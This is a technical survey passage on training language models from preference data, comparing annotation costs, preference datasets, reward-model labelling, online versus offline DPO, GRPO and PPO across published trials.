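Annotators probably spend much of their time reading. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), they took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a difficult question. When they also marked individual passages, they took 455 seconds, 9% longer, and their annotations yielded about ten training pairs instead of one. If ranking works the same way, each extra response mainly adds the time needed to read it.

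People can rank items without comparing every pair. In *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022), a sorting algorithm chose which of 50 medical images to compare next. This took about 210 comparisons instead of 1,225, and an expert finished in 10.6 minutes instead of 25.1. Sorting saves little on short lists, since four responses can take five comparisons instead of six. The study didn't time people ranking four texts against people choosing between two, although the InstructGPT team reported that they collected comparisons faster by having people rank responses.

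For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, trained annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each preference pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. At those prices, 100,000 pairs would cost $10,000 to $70,000.

A model judge is much cheaper and can rank a whole list in one call. *Tuna* (2023) used a single GPT-4 call to rank four responses. Judging them in pairs would have taken six calls and could have produced cycles. *HAF-RM* (2024) had a model rank eight responses in two groups of four, since ranking all eight at once might be less precise. The model then ranked the best two from each group, which gave the top two of the eight in three calls.

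*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) tested whether showing a judge several responses together helps it choose the best one. On lists of four to eight responses, scoring several in one context improved the choice on two collections, made little difference on a third and made it worse on a fourth.

### What the main datasets hold

Cho notes that almost all open preference datasets consist of pairs. One of the most widely used is Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which people compared two responses for helpfulness or harmlessness. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports 161,000 training comparisons and 8,550 test comparisons in HH-RLHF. A listwise loss needs more than two responses per prompt, so Song and colleagues added responses from Alpaca and ChatGPT.

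More than 13,500 volunteers created the OpenAssistant dataset by writing prompts and replies in 35 languages and ranking two or more replies to the same message (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). The dataset contains over 10,000 complete conversation trees, in which each message can have several replies.

Several volunteers ranked each set of replies, and the project merged their rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. For each pair of replies, the method counts how many people preferred each one. It then accepts the pairwise results from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would create a cycle. If two people rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, the merged order is A, B, C, because all three prefer A and B to C and two of them prefer A to B. A Plackett-Luce loss computed on that order treats the divided vote on A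 and B the same as the unanimous votes.

UltraFeedback has four responses to each of 63,967 prompts, drawn from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It scored the four responses to each prompt together to keep the standard consistent. Because the labels are scores, the dataset suits every family of methods in the requirements table. Cui and colleagues derived 340,025 pairs from it, which is 89% of the maximum of six per prompt. Most of the missing pairs are presumably ties. On 400 test pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three students 68.6% of the time, while each student agreed with that majority 60 to 63% of the time.

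Nectar has seven responses per prompt, which GPT-4 ranked, so it suits ranking losses but not score-weighted ones. GPT-4 tends to favour the first and second responses in a list, and Nectar's developers had to work around this, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*. The Decoder also reports that the dataset covers 183,000 prompts and 3.8 million pairs, which matches the 21 pairs in a ranking of seven.

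A human dataset can also record ties. For *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, annotators first scored each response, then compared those with equal scores, and finally gave one ranking, such as A > C > B = D > E. GraphDPO or POLPO could use such a ranking directly. Ties are common when annotators may choose them. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that they make up 26% of the annotations in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four human judgements each.

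More recent work has paid closer attention to label quality. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has three to five people judge each pair. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which used a mixture of 16 million pairs, found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to its starting set brought almost no gain. Adding pairs curated through both human and automated checks steadily improved the reward model.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) compared five open datasets using the same DPO settings. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average score over 14 benchmarks ranged from 50.2% with the worst dataset to 54.0% with the best. In four of the five datasets, a separate reward model gave the preferred response the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs. The reward model makes mistakes too, so some of the labels it contradicts may be correct. But using its scores and ratings of the prompts to filter and combine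 the datasets produced a dataset that was 30% smaller than the best single one and trained better models.

### Reward models behind the list labels

Listwise losses have no reward model in their formulas, but they often train on labels that a reward model produced. Reward models labelled the data in the main trials of LiPO and soft NDCG, in MPO's second trial and in AMPO. GPT-4 supplied the judgements in UltraFeedback and Nectar. Other labels come mainly from human rankings, such as OpenAssistant's, and from automatic checks on mathematics and code.

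A developer without suitable labels therefore has to train or obtain a reward model and run it on K responses per prompt, but does not have to keep it in memory while training the policy. The policy will also learn some of the reward model's mistakes. *Starling-RM-34B* warns that its reward model, trained on Nectar's rankings, probably shares GPT-4's preference for longer responses and certain formats. A listwise loss on that model's scores would not remove the bias. In reinforcement learning, the policy can also be rewarded for new responses that the reward model overrates. A fixed list prevents this, but the protection weakens if the developer keeps sampling and scoring new lists.

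A small set of human labels can correct part of the bias. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, start from examples with both a human and a model label. The difference between the gradients that the two labels produce gives an estimate of the model judge's bias, which they subtract from the gradient on a much larger set of model labels. Removing all of the estimated bias would add the noise of the small human sample, so they remove only a share, a. When model labels are plentiful, the best share is

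a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the bias, n is the number of human-labelled examples in the batch, and S measures the noise in the human labels that the model labels cannot predict. If B² equals S/n, the method removes half of the bias. With nine times as many human labels, it removes 90%. The method did better than earlier ways of combining the two kinds of label, in tests on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

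### Spending a fixed labelling budget

With a fixed budget, more responses per prompt mean fewer prompts. The calculation above favours lists if reading takes most of the labelling time, but it doesn't account for the variety of prompts. Ranking four answers about the Moon gives little information about what people want from a poem or a legal summary.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) examined this trade-off for the data used to test reward models, not to train them. It fixed the number of simulated comparisons, varied the number of responses per prompt, and checked how well a reward model's accuracy predicted the quality of the resulting policy. More responses per prompt improved the prediction when the policy picked the best of several samples, though the benefit shrank quickly. They brought no significant advantage with PPO. Because the study fixed the number of comparisons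 rather than reading time, it also didn't measure the main saving from lists. LiPO tried different list sizes in training, but its longer lists also had more labels, so its results don't settle the question for training data.

A developer who can't afford to label every pair must also choose which ones to send to the judge. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) recommends choosing pairs with a small predicted difference in reward, because a label adds little if the model could already predict it. It also recommends spending more of the budget in early rounds of training. But the labels in these experiments came from a simulated judge, and every pair cost the same. People take longer to judge some pairs than others, and the repeat judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that people are least reliable on close pairs.

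In the Moon example, the policy's implicit rewards differ least for C and D, at 0.0 and −0.1. The rule would therefore select the two worst answers for the judge to compare, although the policy already ranks them correctly, and would miss the policy's mistake on A and B. A small predicted difference indicates uncertainty but doesn't show that the predicted order is wrong.

The work Lambert describes on pairs from a strong and a weak model instead supports using pairs with large gaps in quality. However, the two recommendations concern different decisions. A close pair may be the most informative to label, while a pair with a large gap is more likely to be labelled correctly and so may be safer to train on.

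When a reward model has already scored a long list of responses, labels are plentiful and the remaining choice is which pairs to train on. *Dr. SoW* (2024) samples 32 responses per prompt, takes the highest-scoring one as the chosen response and picks the rejected one at random from the rest, after a filter that keeps their lengths similar. The aim is to vary the rejected responses and reduce reward hacking. Without the length filter, this rule would pair A with B, C and D equally often in the Moon list, so a third of the pairs would be A over B. Training on only the best and worst responses leaves out that comparison.

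## Fixed responses and freshly sampled ones

A set of judged responses goes out of date as the policy trains on it. The pairs may correct mistakes that the policy has stopped making and contain no examples of its new ones. PPO and GRPO avoid this by sampling new responses throughout training, whereas DPO in its original form uses a fixed set of pairs. Comparisons of DPO with RLHF therefore often change both the loss and the source of the responses, as in Li's oxRL trial, which compared GRPO with offline DPO.

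The choice of loss is largely independent of whether the responses are fixed or freshly sampled. DPO's loss works on any judged pair, including one the policy has just generated. Yao and colleagues argue in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* that losses like GRPO's can also work on older responses if training restrains the updates and controls the mix of data.

### From offline to online DPO

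In offline DPO, a developer collects the responses and judgements once, freezes the reference policy and trains on the pairs. Iterative DPO adds new responses in rounds. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Fit a separate preference model to the original pairs.
2. Take some of the prompts, have the current policy write K responses to each, and let the preference model pick the best and the worst.
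3. Train the policy on these new pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.
4. Return to step 2 with the updated policy and a different set of prompts.

Online DPO shortens each round to a single update. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference between online and offline DPO with a setting, s, which is the number of updates before the policy's weights are copied again to the machines that generate responses. Online DPO has s = 1, offline DPO copies the weights only at the start, and the paper calls anything in between semi-online. A larger s saves time because the generating machines can work through many prompts in parallel without waiting for the next update.

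Freshly sampled responses have no preference labels, and people cannot judge them fast enough for a training run that needs new labels every few seconds. A reward model, a language model acting as judge or an automatic check has to label them instead. Online DPO therefore usually uses the reward model that DPO was designed to avoid, although it still needs no value model.

Using a reward model to label fresh responses also brings back its mistakes. The half-trained reward model from the earlier example scored B highest and D lowest of the four Moon responses. If the policy had just written them, the new pair would be B over D, although the careful judge would have chosen A over D. One such mistake does little harm, but a reward model that consistently overrates padding will select padded answers in every round.

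The developer must also decide whether to update the reference policy. Replacing it with the current policy resets every implicit reward to zero, and the penalty then applies to distance from the new reference. With a beta of 0.1, B's implicit reward of 0.5 meant that B was 148 times as likely as under the original reference policy. If a second round ended at the same implicit reward, B would be about 22,000 times as likely as under the original, so beta no longer limits the total distance from that policy in the same way.

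Fresh sampling can change which policy is optimal for DPO. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a single optimum for each mix of sampled responses. If people's choices follow Bradley-Terry and the policy can represent the true reward, that optimum is the same for every mix that covers all the responses. Suppose instead that 80% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer C to A. When the policy mostly writes A, most comparisons involve A, and C ranks highest because it usually beats A. Once the policy mostly writes C, B ranks highest, and then A again. A strong penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy would dampen this cycle.

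### What explained the gap in 2024

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) kept the loss fixed and changed the source of the responses. They relabelled four preference datasets with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which stood in for human judges. In the offline runs, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy on those pairs with the IPO loss. In the online runs, they fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs and used it to label new responses from the policy.

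Online and offline runs both eventually over-optimised. But at a given KL divergence from the SFT policy, online training generally had the higher win rate, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The team tuned the settings only for the offline runs, so tuning is unlikely to explain the lead. Both kinds of run started from the same pairs, so the online runs didn't have more human judgements.

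They then tested five possible explanations. One was that online training uses a wider variety of responses. To test this, they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. In the original order, these pairs would have reproduced the online run exactly. Training on the shuffled pairs worked little better than training on the ordinary offline data, except on comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that responses can be slightly out of date.

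Higher-quality data did not close the gap either. Training on pairs generated entirely by a finished online policy produced a model only slightly better than the SFT policy, even though the online policy itself was much better.

The separate preference model did judge pairs more accurately than a policy, as the third explanation proposed, but a policy's accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of its own responses. Offline policies ordered 60 to 70% of the fixed pairs correctly, while the online policies, which wrote better responses, stayed below 50%. Chen and colleagues' runs had shown a similar mismatch between how well a policy ranks responses and how well it writes them.

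Offline training still trailed online training on most datasets when SFT on the better of two responses replaced the IPO loss. With SFT, however, training on the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so the variety of the data may matter more for some losses than others. The gap narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters, and the experiments do not show whether larger policies would close it.

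Data close to the policy's starting point did help. Offline training did better when the SFT policy had written at least one response in each pair than when two later policies had written both, even if those policies differed greatly in quality. This may also explain why shuffling hurt, because it gave the policy pairs from late in the online run before it could write anything like them. A developer who cannot sample during training can still apply this by generating the initial pairs with the SFT model.

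### When fresh samples matter less

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that the benefit of fresh responses depends on how far the policy has to move. They made tasks in which the reward depended only on a response's length, and varied how many responses PPO sampled before updating on them in batches of 64. When PPO sampled 64 responses, every update used fresh ones, but when it sampled 256, the later updates used responses from an earlier version of the policy.

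Fresh samples helped when the best responses were the shortest ones, which the starting policy rarely wrote. They made little difference when the best responses were of average length for the data. On the Moon question, an SFT model that usually writes something like A may need only to learn to avoid D, and fixed pairs can teach that. A model that rarely writes A has to reach it through a series of better answers, and the original pairs cover only the start of that series.

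Tajwar and colleagues also applied the DPO loss to fresh samples labelled by a reward model. On the length tasks where the policy had to move far from its starting point, this beat both offline DPO and PPO, so the sampling and the loss each helped. PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch of samples as with one, probably because clipping limits the effect of stale responses.

### Trials with current losses

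Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two kinds of task. For mathematics, an automatic check marked answers right or wrong. For general chat requests, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. For the results in the table, GPT-4 Turbo judged the AlpacaEval 2 responses and GPT-4o judged the Arena-Hard responses.

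| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | too unstable | too unstable |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | not reported | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

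The offline responses came from the same starting model, so offline DPO already used the kind of data that Tang and colleagues recommend. Sampling responses from updated versions of the model still added 5 points in mathematics and 30 on AlpacaEval 2. The choice between online DPO and GRPO mattered much less. They were within a standard error of each other on Math500, and online DPO led on three of the four combinations of chat benchmark and judge. In mathematics, using responses from a model up to 100 updates old caused no measurable loss, but the same setting was unstable on chat.

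The chat gains partly reflect the reward model's biases. Responses grew longer during training, and to limit this effect the team divided rewards by length when choosing checkpoints. Online DPO on chat prompts alone cut the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and math prompts together raised it to 57.3% and kept the chat gains. Fresh sampling makes a policy better at earning the reward it trains on, even when that reward omits something the developer cares about.

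He, Qu and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*. They trained Qwen2 7B with judgements from a 72-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the results with the starting policy. SLiC is a hinge loss, and RLOO is a relative of GRPO that compares each response with the average of the others in its group.

| Method | Responses | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean |
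|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | fixed | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% | 75.5% |
| SimPO | fixed | 64.6% | 86.5% | 68.3% | 73.1% |
| DPO | fresh | 78.5% | 88.9% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| IPO | fresh | 76.3% | 88.2% | 84.9% | 83.1% |
| SLiC | fresh | 78.3% | 91.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% |
| PPO | fresh | 72.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 78.8% |
| RLOO | fresh | 77.6% | 88.0% | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| GRPO | fresh | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% | 85.2% |
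| DAR | fresh | 98.3% | 93.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% |

Sampling fresh responses raised DPO's mean by about 8 points. Apart from PPO and DAR, the online methods finished within about 2 points of one another, whether they used a preference loss or reinforcement learning. He et al. write that every online method beat the offline ones, but PPO scored lower than both offline methods on helpfulness, so fresh sampling does not make up for a method's other weaknesses.

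DAR, He and colleagues' own method, trains by weighted imitation of fresh responses, with a KL penalty measured from a blend of the starting and current policies. Its large lead on summaries shows that the training method can still matter a good deal when the responses are fresh, although on harmlessness it led GRPO by only 0.3 points.

### How much of the gain comes from the preference model

Iterative DPO adds both new responses and a separate preference model to offline DPO. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the two. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and used a larger reward model for both the original labels and the final evaluations. Their method, DP3O, fits a preference model but generates no new responses. It uses the preference model's probabilities to soften the labels on the original pairs. For example, if A was labelled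 better than B and the preference model gives A a 60% chance of beating B, the target becomes a mixture of 100% and 60%.

The table gives win rates over the SFT policy, first with clean labels and then with some of the original labels reversed. Each round of iterative DPO used a third of the prompts.

| Method | Clean labels | 30% reversed | 45% reversed | Training hours, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
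| Offline DPO | 78.6% | 66.0% | 52.1% | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 82.7% | 71.4% | 54.2% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 53.0% | 53.4% | 24.4% | |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 78.0% | 57.6% | 18.7% | |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 84.3% | 67.2% | 16.8% | 2.67 |

With clean labels, DP3O closed about 70% of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. It closed only about 40% in a harder test against the dataset's preferred responses, where offline DPO won 47.9% of the comparisons, DP3O 53.2% and iterative DPO 61.1%. The preference model therefore accounts for part of iterative DPO's advantage, which fits Swamy and colleagues' finding that a reward model can extract more from the same preference data. The new responses probably account for much of the rest.

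Iterative DPO overtook offline DPO only in its third round, and it took nearly three times as long. When the original labels were almost random, offline DPO ended close to where it had started, but iterative DPO got worse in each round. The preference model had learned very little, yet step 2 turned its predictions into firm labels, and each new policy was the source of the next round's mistakes. Labels this bad are unlikely in practice, but a developer should test the preference model before starting the first round.

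### Why GRPO with two samples resembles DPO

Once both methods sample fresh responses, their updates look much more alike. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, work this out for answers that are either right, with a reward of 1, or wrong, with a reward of 0. If a share p of the group is right, the rewards have a mean of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Right answers then have an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and wrong ones have −√(p/(1 − p)). Before clipping has any effect, and leaving aside differences in length, the average update over the group is

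√(p(1 − p)) × [average ∇ log π of the right answers − average ∇ log π of the wrong answers]

With one right and one wrong answer, GRPO's gradient is half of ∇ log π(right) − ∇ log π(wrong), and DPO's gradient contains the same difference. For larger groups, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites GRPO as a contrast over all pairs of a right and a wrong answer. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that GRPO and DPO then differ only in the positive weights they give these pairs.

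On this account, GRPO works well because it contrasts answers to the same prompt, rather than because a large group gives an accurate average reward. The gradients of two answers from one policy share much of their random variation, so subtracting one gradient from the other removes some of the noise. Wu and colleagues tested this by reducing the group from 16 answers to 2. Training with 2 answers kept 98.1% of the performance with an eighth of the responses and 21% of the training time.

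Wu and colleagues leave the KL penalty out of their comparison, but DPO's loss always depends on a reference policy. They also leave out standard GRPO's division of each response's contribution by its length, which can make the two updates point in different directions when the lengths differ.

A more important difference is the weight on each update. Single steps of GRPO and DPO are alike in direction, but DPO's push on a pair fades as the preferred response builds up a lead, while the two-sample GRPO update keeps its factor of one half. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with essentially this unweighted loss, and it ended up repeating the word "when". GRPO relies on fresh samples to keep later steps under control. Once the policy stops writing a bad answer, that answer no longer appears in the group, so the update stops pushing it down. With fixed pairs, the unweighted loss would keep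 pushing it down indefinitely.

The argument also assumes right-or-wrong rewards. With two graded responses, dividing by the standard deviation always gives advantages of 1 and −1, so A (0.9) and B (0.8) would get the same advantages as A and D (0.1). Two-sample GRPO thus uses only the order of the responses, as DPO does, and loses the information about reward gaps that a larger group preserves.

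Small groups also waste many hard prompts. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is 18% with two attempts, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) points out that even eight attempts at a hard question can all fail and teach the policy nothing, while an easy question gets more attempts than it needs. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), groups of two gave the most erratic training of the three sizes tested on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A developer who samples pairs can use the saved compute on more prompts, but that will not help much if most of them are very hard.

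### A new list at every step

Iterative and online DPO often generate K responses but keep only the best and the worst. The others have already been generated and scored, so a listwise loss can use them without further generation or labelling, as GraphDPO and POLPO do.

Fresh sampling also removes some of the differences between losses. If the developer resets the reference policy to the current one before each update, all implicit rewards are zero. DPO on all six pairs then gives every pair a weight of one half, and it pushes A, B, C and D in the ratio 3 : 1 : −1 : −3. GRPO gives the same ratio if the developer awards 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for the ranking. Plackett-Luce gives 9 : 5 : −1 : −13, with a larger share of the downward push on D. The losses still turn judgements into pushes differently, but the policy's earlier progress no longer affects the result.

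In mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues found no substantial difference between averaging the DPO loss over every pair of a right and a wrong answer in the group and using one such pair at random. Adding the GRPO loss made no clear difference either, and GRPO itself gained nothing from groups larger than eight. Online training draws another pair each time it returns to a prompt, so the extra pairs mainly reduce noise, whereas with fixed data any comparisons the developer leaves out are lost permanently. When answers are labelled only right or wrong, a list also provides little more information than a pair. The result may not carry over to graded chat responses, where the middle of the list contains more information.

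Online lists can also become less informative as training goes on. In Lanchantin and colleagues' online mathematics runs, the policy's next-token choices became much less varied, and a policy like that tends to produce several versions of the same answer. Plackett-Luce handles near-copies badly, and a noisy reward model will rank them arbitrarily, but the loss treats that ranking as a real preference. Leaving out ties, as GraphDPO does, or choosing responses that differ in meaning, as AMPO does, should therefore matter more late in an online run than on a fixed dataset of responses from many different models.

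## Trials of DPO against reward-model RLHF

Trials of DPO against reward-model RLHF mostly compare whole pipelines, so they can show which pipeline did better with a given model and dataset, but not which part of it caused the difference. Developers also usually choose between whole pipelines rather than between losses.

The first comparison, by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, favoured DPO. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. In GPT-4's evaluation, the DPO policy's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. DPO also achieved higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence in a test on film reviews. Two larger studies in 2024 found that PPO performed better than DPO.

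### Dialogue and general ability

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that PPO did poorly in academic trials because researchers had set it up badly. They recommended normalising the advantages, using larger batches, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the policy being trained. They then trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The table shows the average score from a separate reward model used only for evaluation, and GPT-4's comparisons of the models' responses with the dataset's preferred ones.

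| Method | Reward score | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 0.523 | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| PRO | 0.529 | 37% | 26% | 37% |
| DPO | 0.611 | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 57% | 21% | 22% |

PPO and DPO are close in the last three columns, but when GPT-4 compared their responses directly, it preferred PPO by 42% to 30%. It also preferred PPO to iterative DPO, by 36% to 28%. The three changes explain little of PPO's lead, since PPO already scored 0.706 without them.

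This trial comes closest to comparing all three families on the same human preferences, but it is a poor test of listwise losses because HH-RLHF has only two responses per prompt, which reduces PRO's ranking term to a pairwise loss. Both RRHF and PRO scored slightly below plain SFT, at 0.532. Song and colleagues tested PRO on longer lists, where it beat RLHF and usually DPO, but a reward model ranked those lists. The GraphDPO and POLPO trials compared listwise losses with GRPO using automatic checks. None of these trials trained models with all three families of methods on human rankings of three or more responses.

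In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on five datasets, starting from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT model. For each dataset, they trained one policy with DPO, then fitted a reward model to the same comparisons and used it to train a second policy with PPO on the same prompts. The table gives PPO's lead over DPO in points.

| Preference data | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
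|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. That lead is statistically significant, but it averages over larger differences in both directions. DPO was more truthful on four of the five datasets. The average also includes factual knowledge, on which the methods never differed by more than 0.7 points.

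The two methods tied on instruction following only because that score combines three tests. PPO did better on both versions of AlpacaEval, which uses a model as the judge, and led by an average of 3.4 points on the second version. DPO must therefore have done better on the third test, IFEval, which checks automatically whether a response obeys precise instructions. A developer who relied only on the model judge would have overestimated PPO's advantage.

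Ivison and colleagues rank preference data as the most important choice, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used for reinforcement learning. With DPO, the average score ranged from 51.5 on the worst of 14 datasets to 61.0 on the best, a difference far larger than the gap between algorithms. The ranking depends partly on which datasets they included. Few developers would train on the worst one alone, and Nectar, the best dataset after UltraFeedback, was only 1.8 points behind it. Even a small change in labelling could matter as much as the algorithm. Averaging UltraFeedback's separate scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, instead of using its single overall score, raised DPO's result by 0.7 points, the same as PPO's average lead.

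### Safety

Xu and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, which labels each response as safe or unsafe and marks which response in each pair is safer and which is more helpful. For training, they treated the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They used the dataset's evaluation models to measure the share of safe responses and to score helpfulness relative to Beaver, a model released with the data. The second, third and fourth DPO rows each add one change to the row above.

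| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Leaving out pairs with two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| Leaving out pairs with two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

Running SFT on safe responses first made the DPO-trained model much safer. The original starting model had learned from a different dataset, so the responses in the preference pairs were unlike its own. The result agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that offline training works better on data close to the policy's starting point.

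Xu and colleagues concluded that PPO was more helpful than DPO, using the DPO policy that was 95.8% safe for their main comparison. However, that policy was trained without pairs of two safe responses, the only pairs whose labels reward helpfulness. With those pairs included, DPO was more helpful than PPO but much less safe. A fairer conclusion is that no DPO run matched PPO's safety without being much less helpful. When PPO also started from the SFT model trained on safe responses, it was 99.6% safe and scored +4.47 on helpfulness.

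In Ivison and colleagues' trial, PPO's average lead of 2.3 points over DPO on safety came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where volunteers often preferred toxic answers. Training on those votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the methods were within 0.7 points of each other. PPO may therefore be less affected by harmful labels, though one dataset is little evidence. When the labels are sound, PPO has no clear safety benefit over DPO.

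### Code and mathematics

PPO's clearest advantage over DPO is in coding, where it scored higher with all five of Ivison and colleagues' datasets. They also found that PPO policies were far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematical problems, even without examples of this, which may explain part of PPO's lead on reasoning. Li's results for GRPO on school mathematics are consistent with this lead.

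Xu and colleagues reported much larger gaps on competitive programming with Code Llama 34B. PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise, so these trials compare DPO with reinforcement learning without a reward model. The first column below shows the share of introductory APPS problems solved within five attempts. For CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten.

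| Training | APPS, introductory | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO | not run | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 22.4% |

PPO's performance on APPS depended heavily on the three changes. Without them, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, far fewer than iterative DPO and less than half as many as SFT. Larger batches and normalised advantages accounted for most of the improvement. With a 7-billion-parameter model, even the improved PPO was slightly worse than SFT.

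DPO's score of zero on CodeContests also shouldn't count as its normal performance on code, because the run had collapsed and the policy had started to write meaningless fragments. In the later POLPO and GraphDPO trials, DPO raised the starting model's score on APPS.

PPO can improve further with unlabelled prompts that match the test. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO on prompts from the GSM8K training set with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on new GSM8K problems rose from 46% to 62%. With UltraFeedback prompts, the best result was 58%. But for a policy based on Llama 3 8B, mixing in mathematics and code prompts lowered the average score over all skills from 65.8 to 58.9 and the reasoning score by 20 points.

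### Better reward models and a ceiling

Ivison and colleagues found that a better reward model had only a small effect, though it should widen RLHF's lead over DPO if the reward model is RLHF's weak point. The table shows the results of replacing the reward model in their best PPO run. RewardBench measures how often a reward model prefers the correct response in a pair.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPO policy, GSM8K | PPO policy, average |
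|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, trained on UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 53.0% | 62.2 |
| 13B, trained on a larger mixture | 79.8 | 51.0% | 61.6 |
| 70B, trained on UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 58.0% | 62.8 |
| 70B, trained on the larger mixture | 73.9 | 51.5% | 61.8 |

DPO on UltraFeedback averaged 61.0, and PPO beat it with every reward model, by 0.6 to 1.8 points. The larger UltraFeedback reward model helped mainly in mathematics. Among the PPO policies, the one trained with the reward model that scored best on the benchmark had the lowest average.

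Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, repeated the experiment with a newer model and 17 reward models. In their harder benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. They ran PPO from Tülu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and compared the results with the released Tülu 3 8B DPO model, which averaged 60.3. The DPO model had been trained on the preference data they also used for their reward models.

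The best PPO policy beat the DPO model. However, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as DPO's, so improving the reward model further helped little. Malik and colleagues also tried many reward models and settings for PPO and reported the best checkpoint from each, but compared them with a single finished DPO model. That selection alone could produce a narrow lead.

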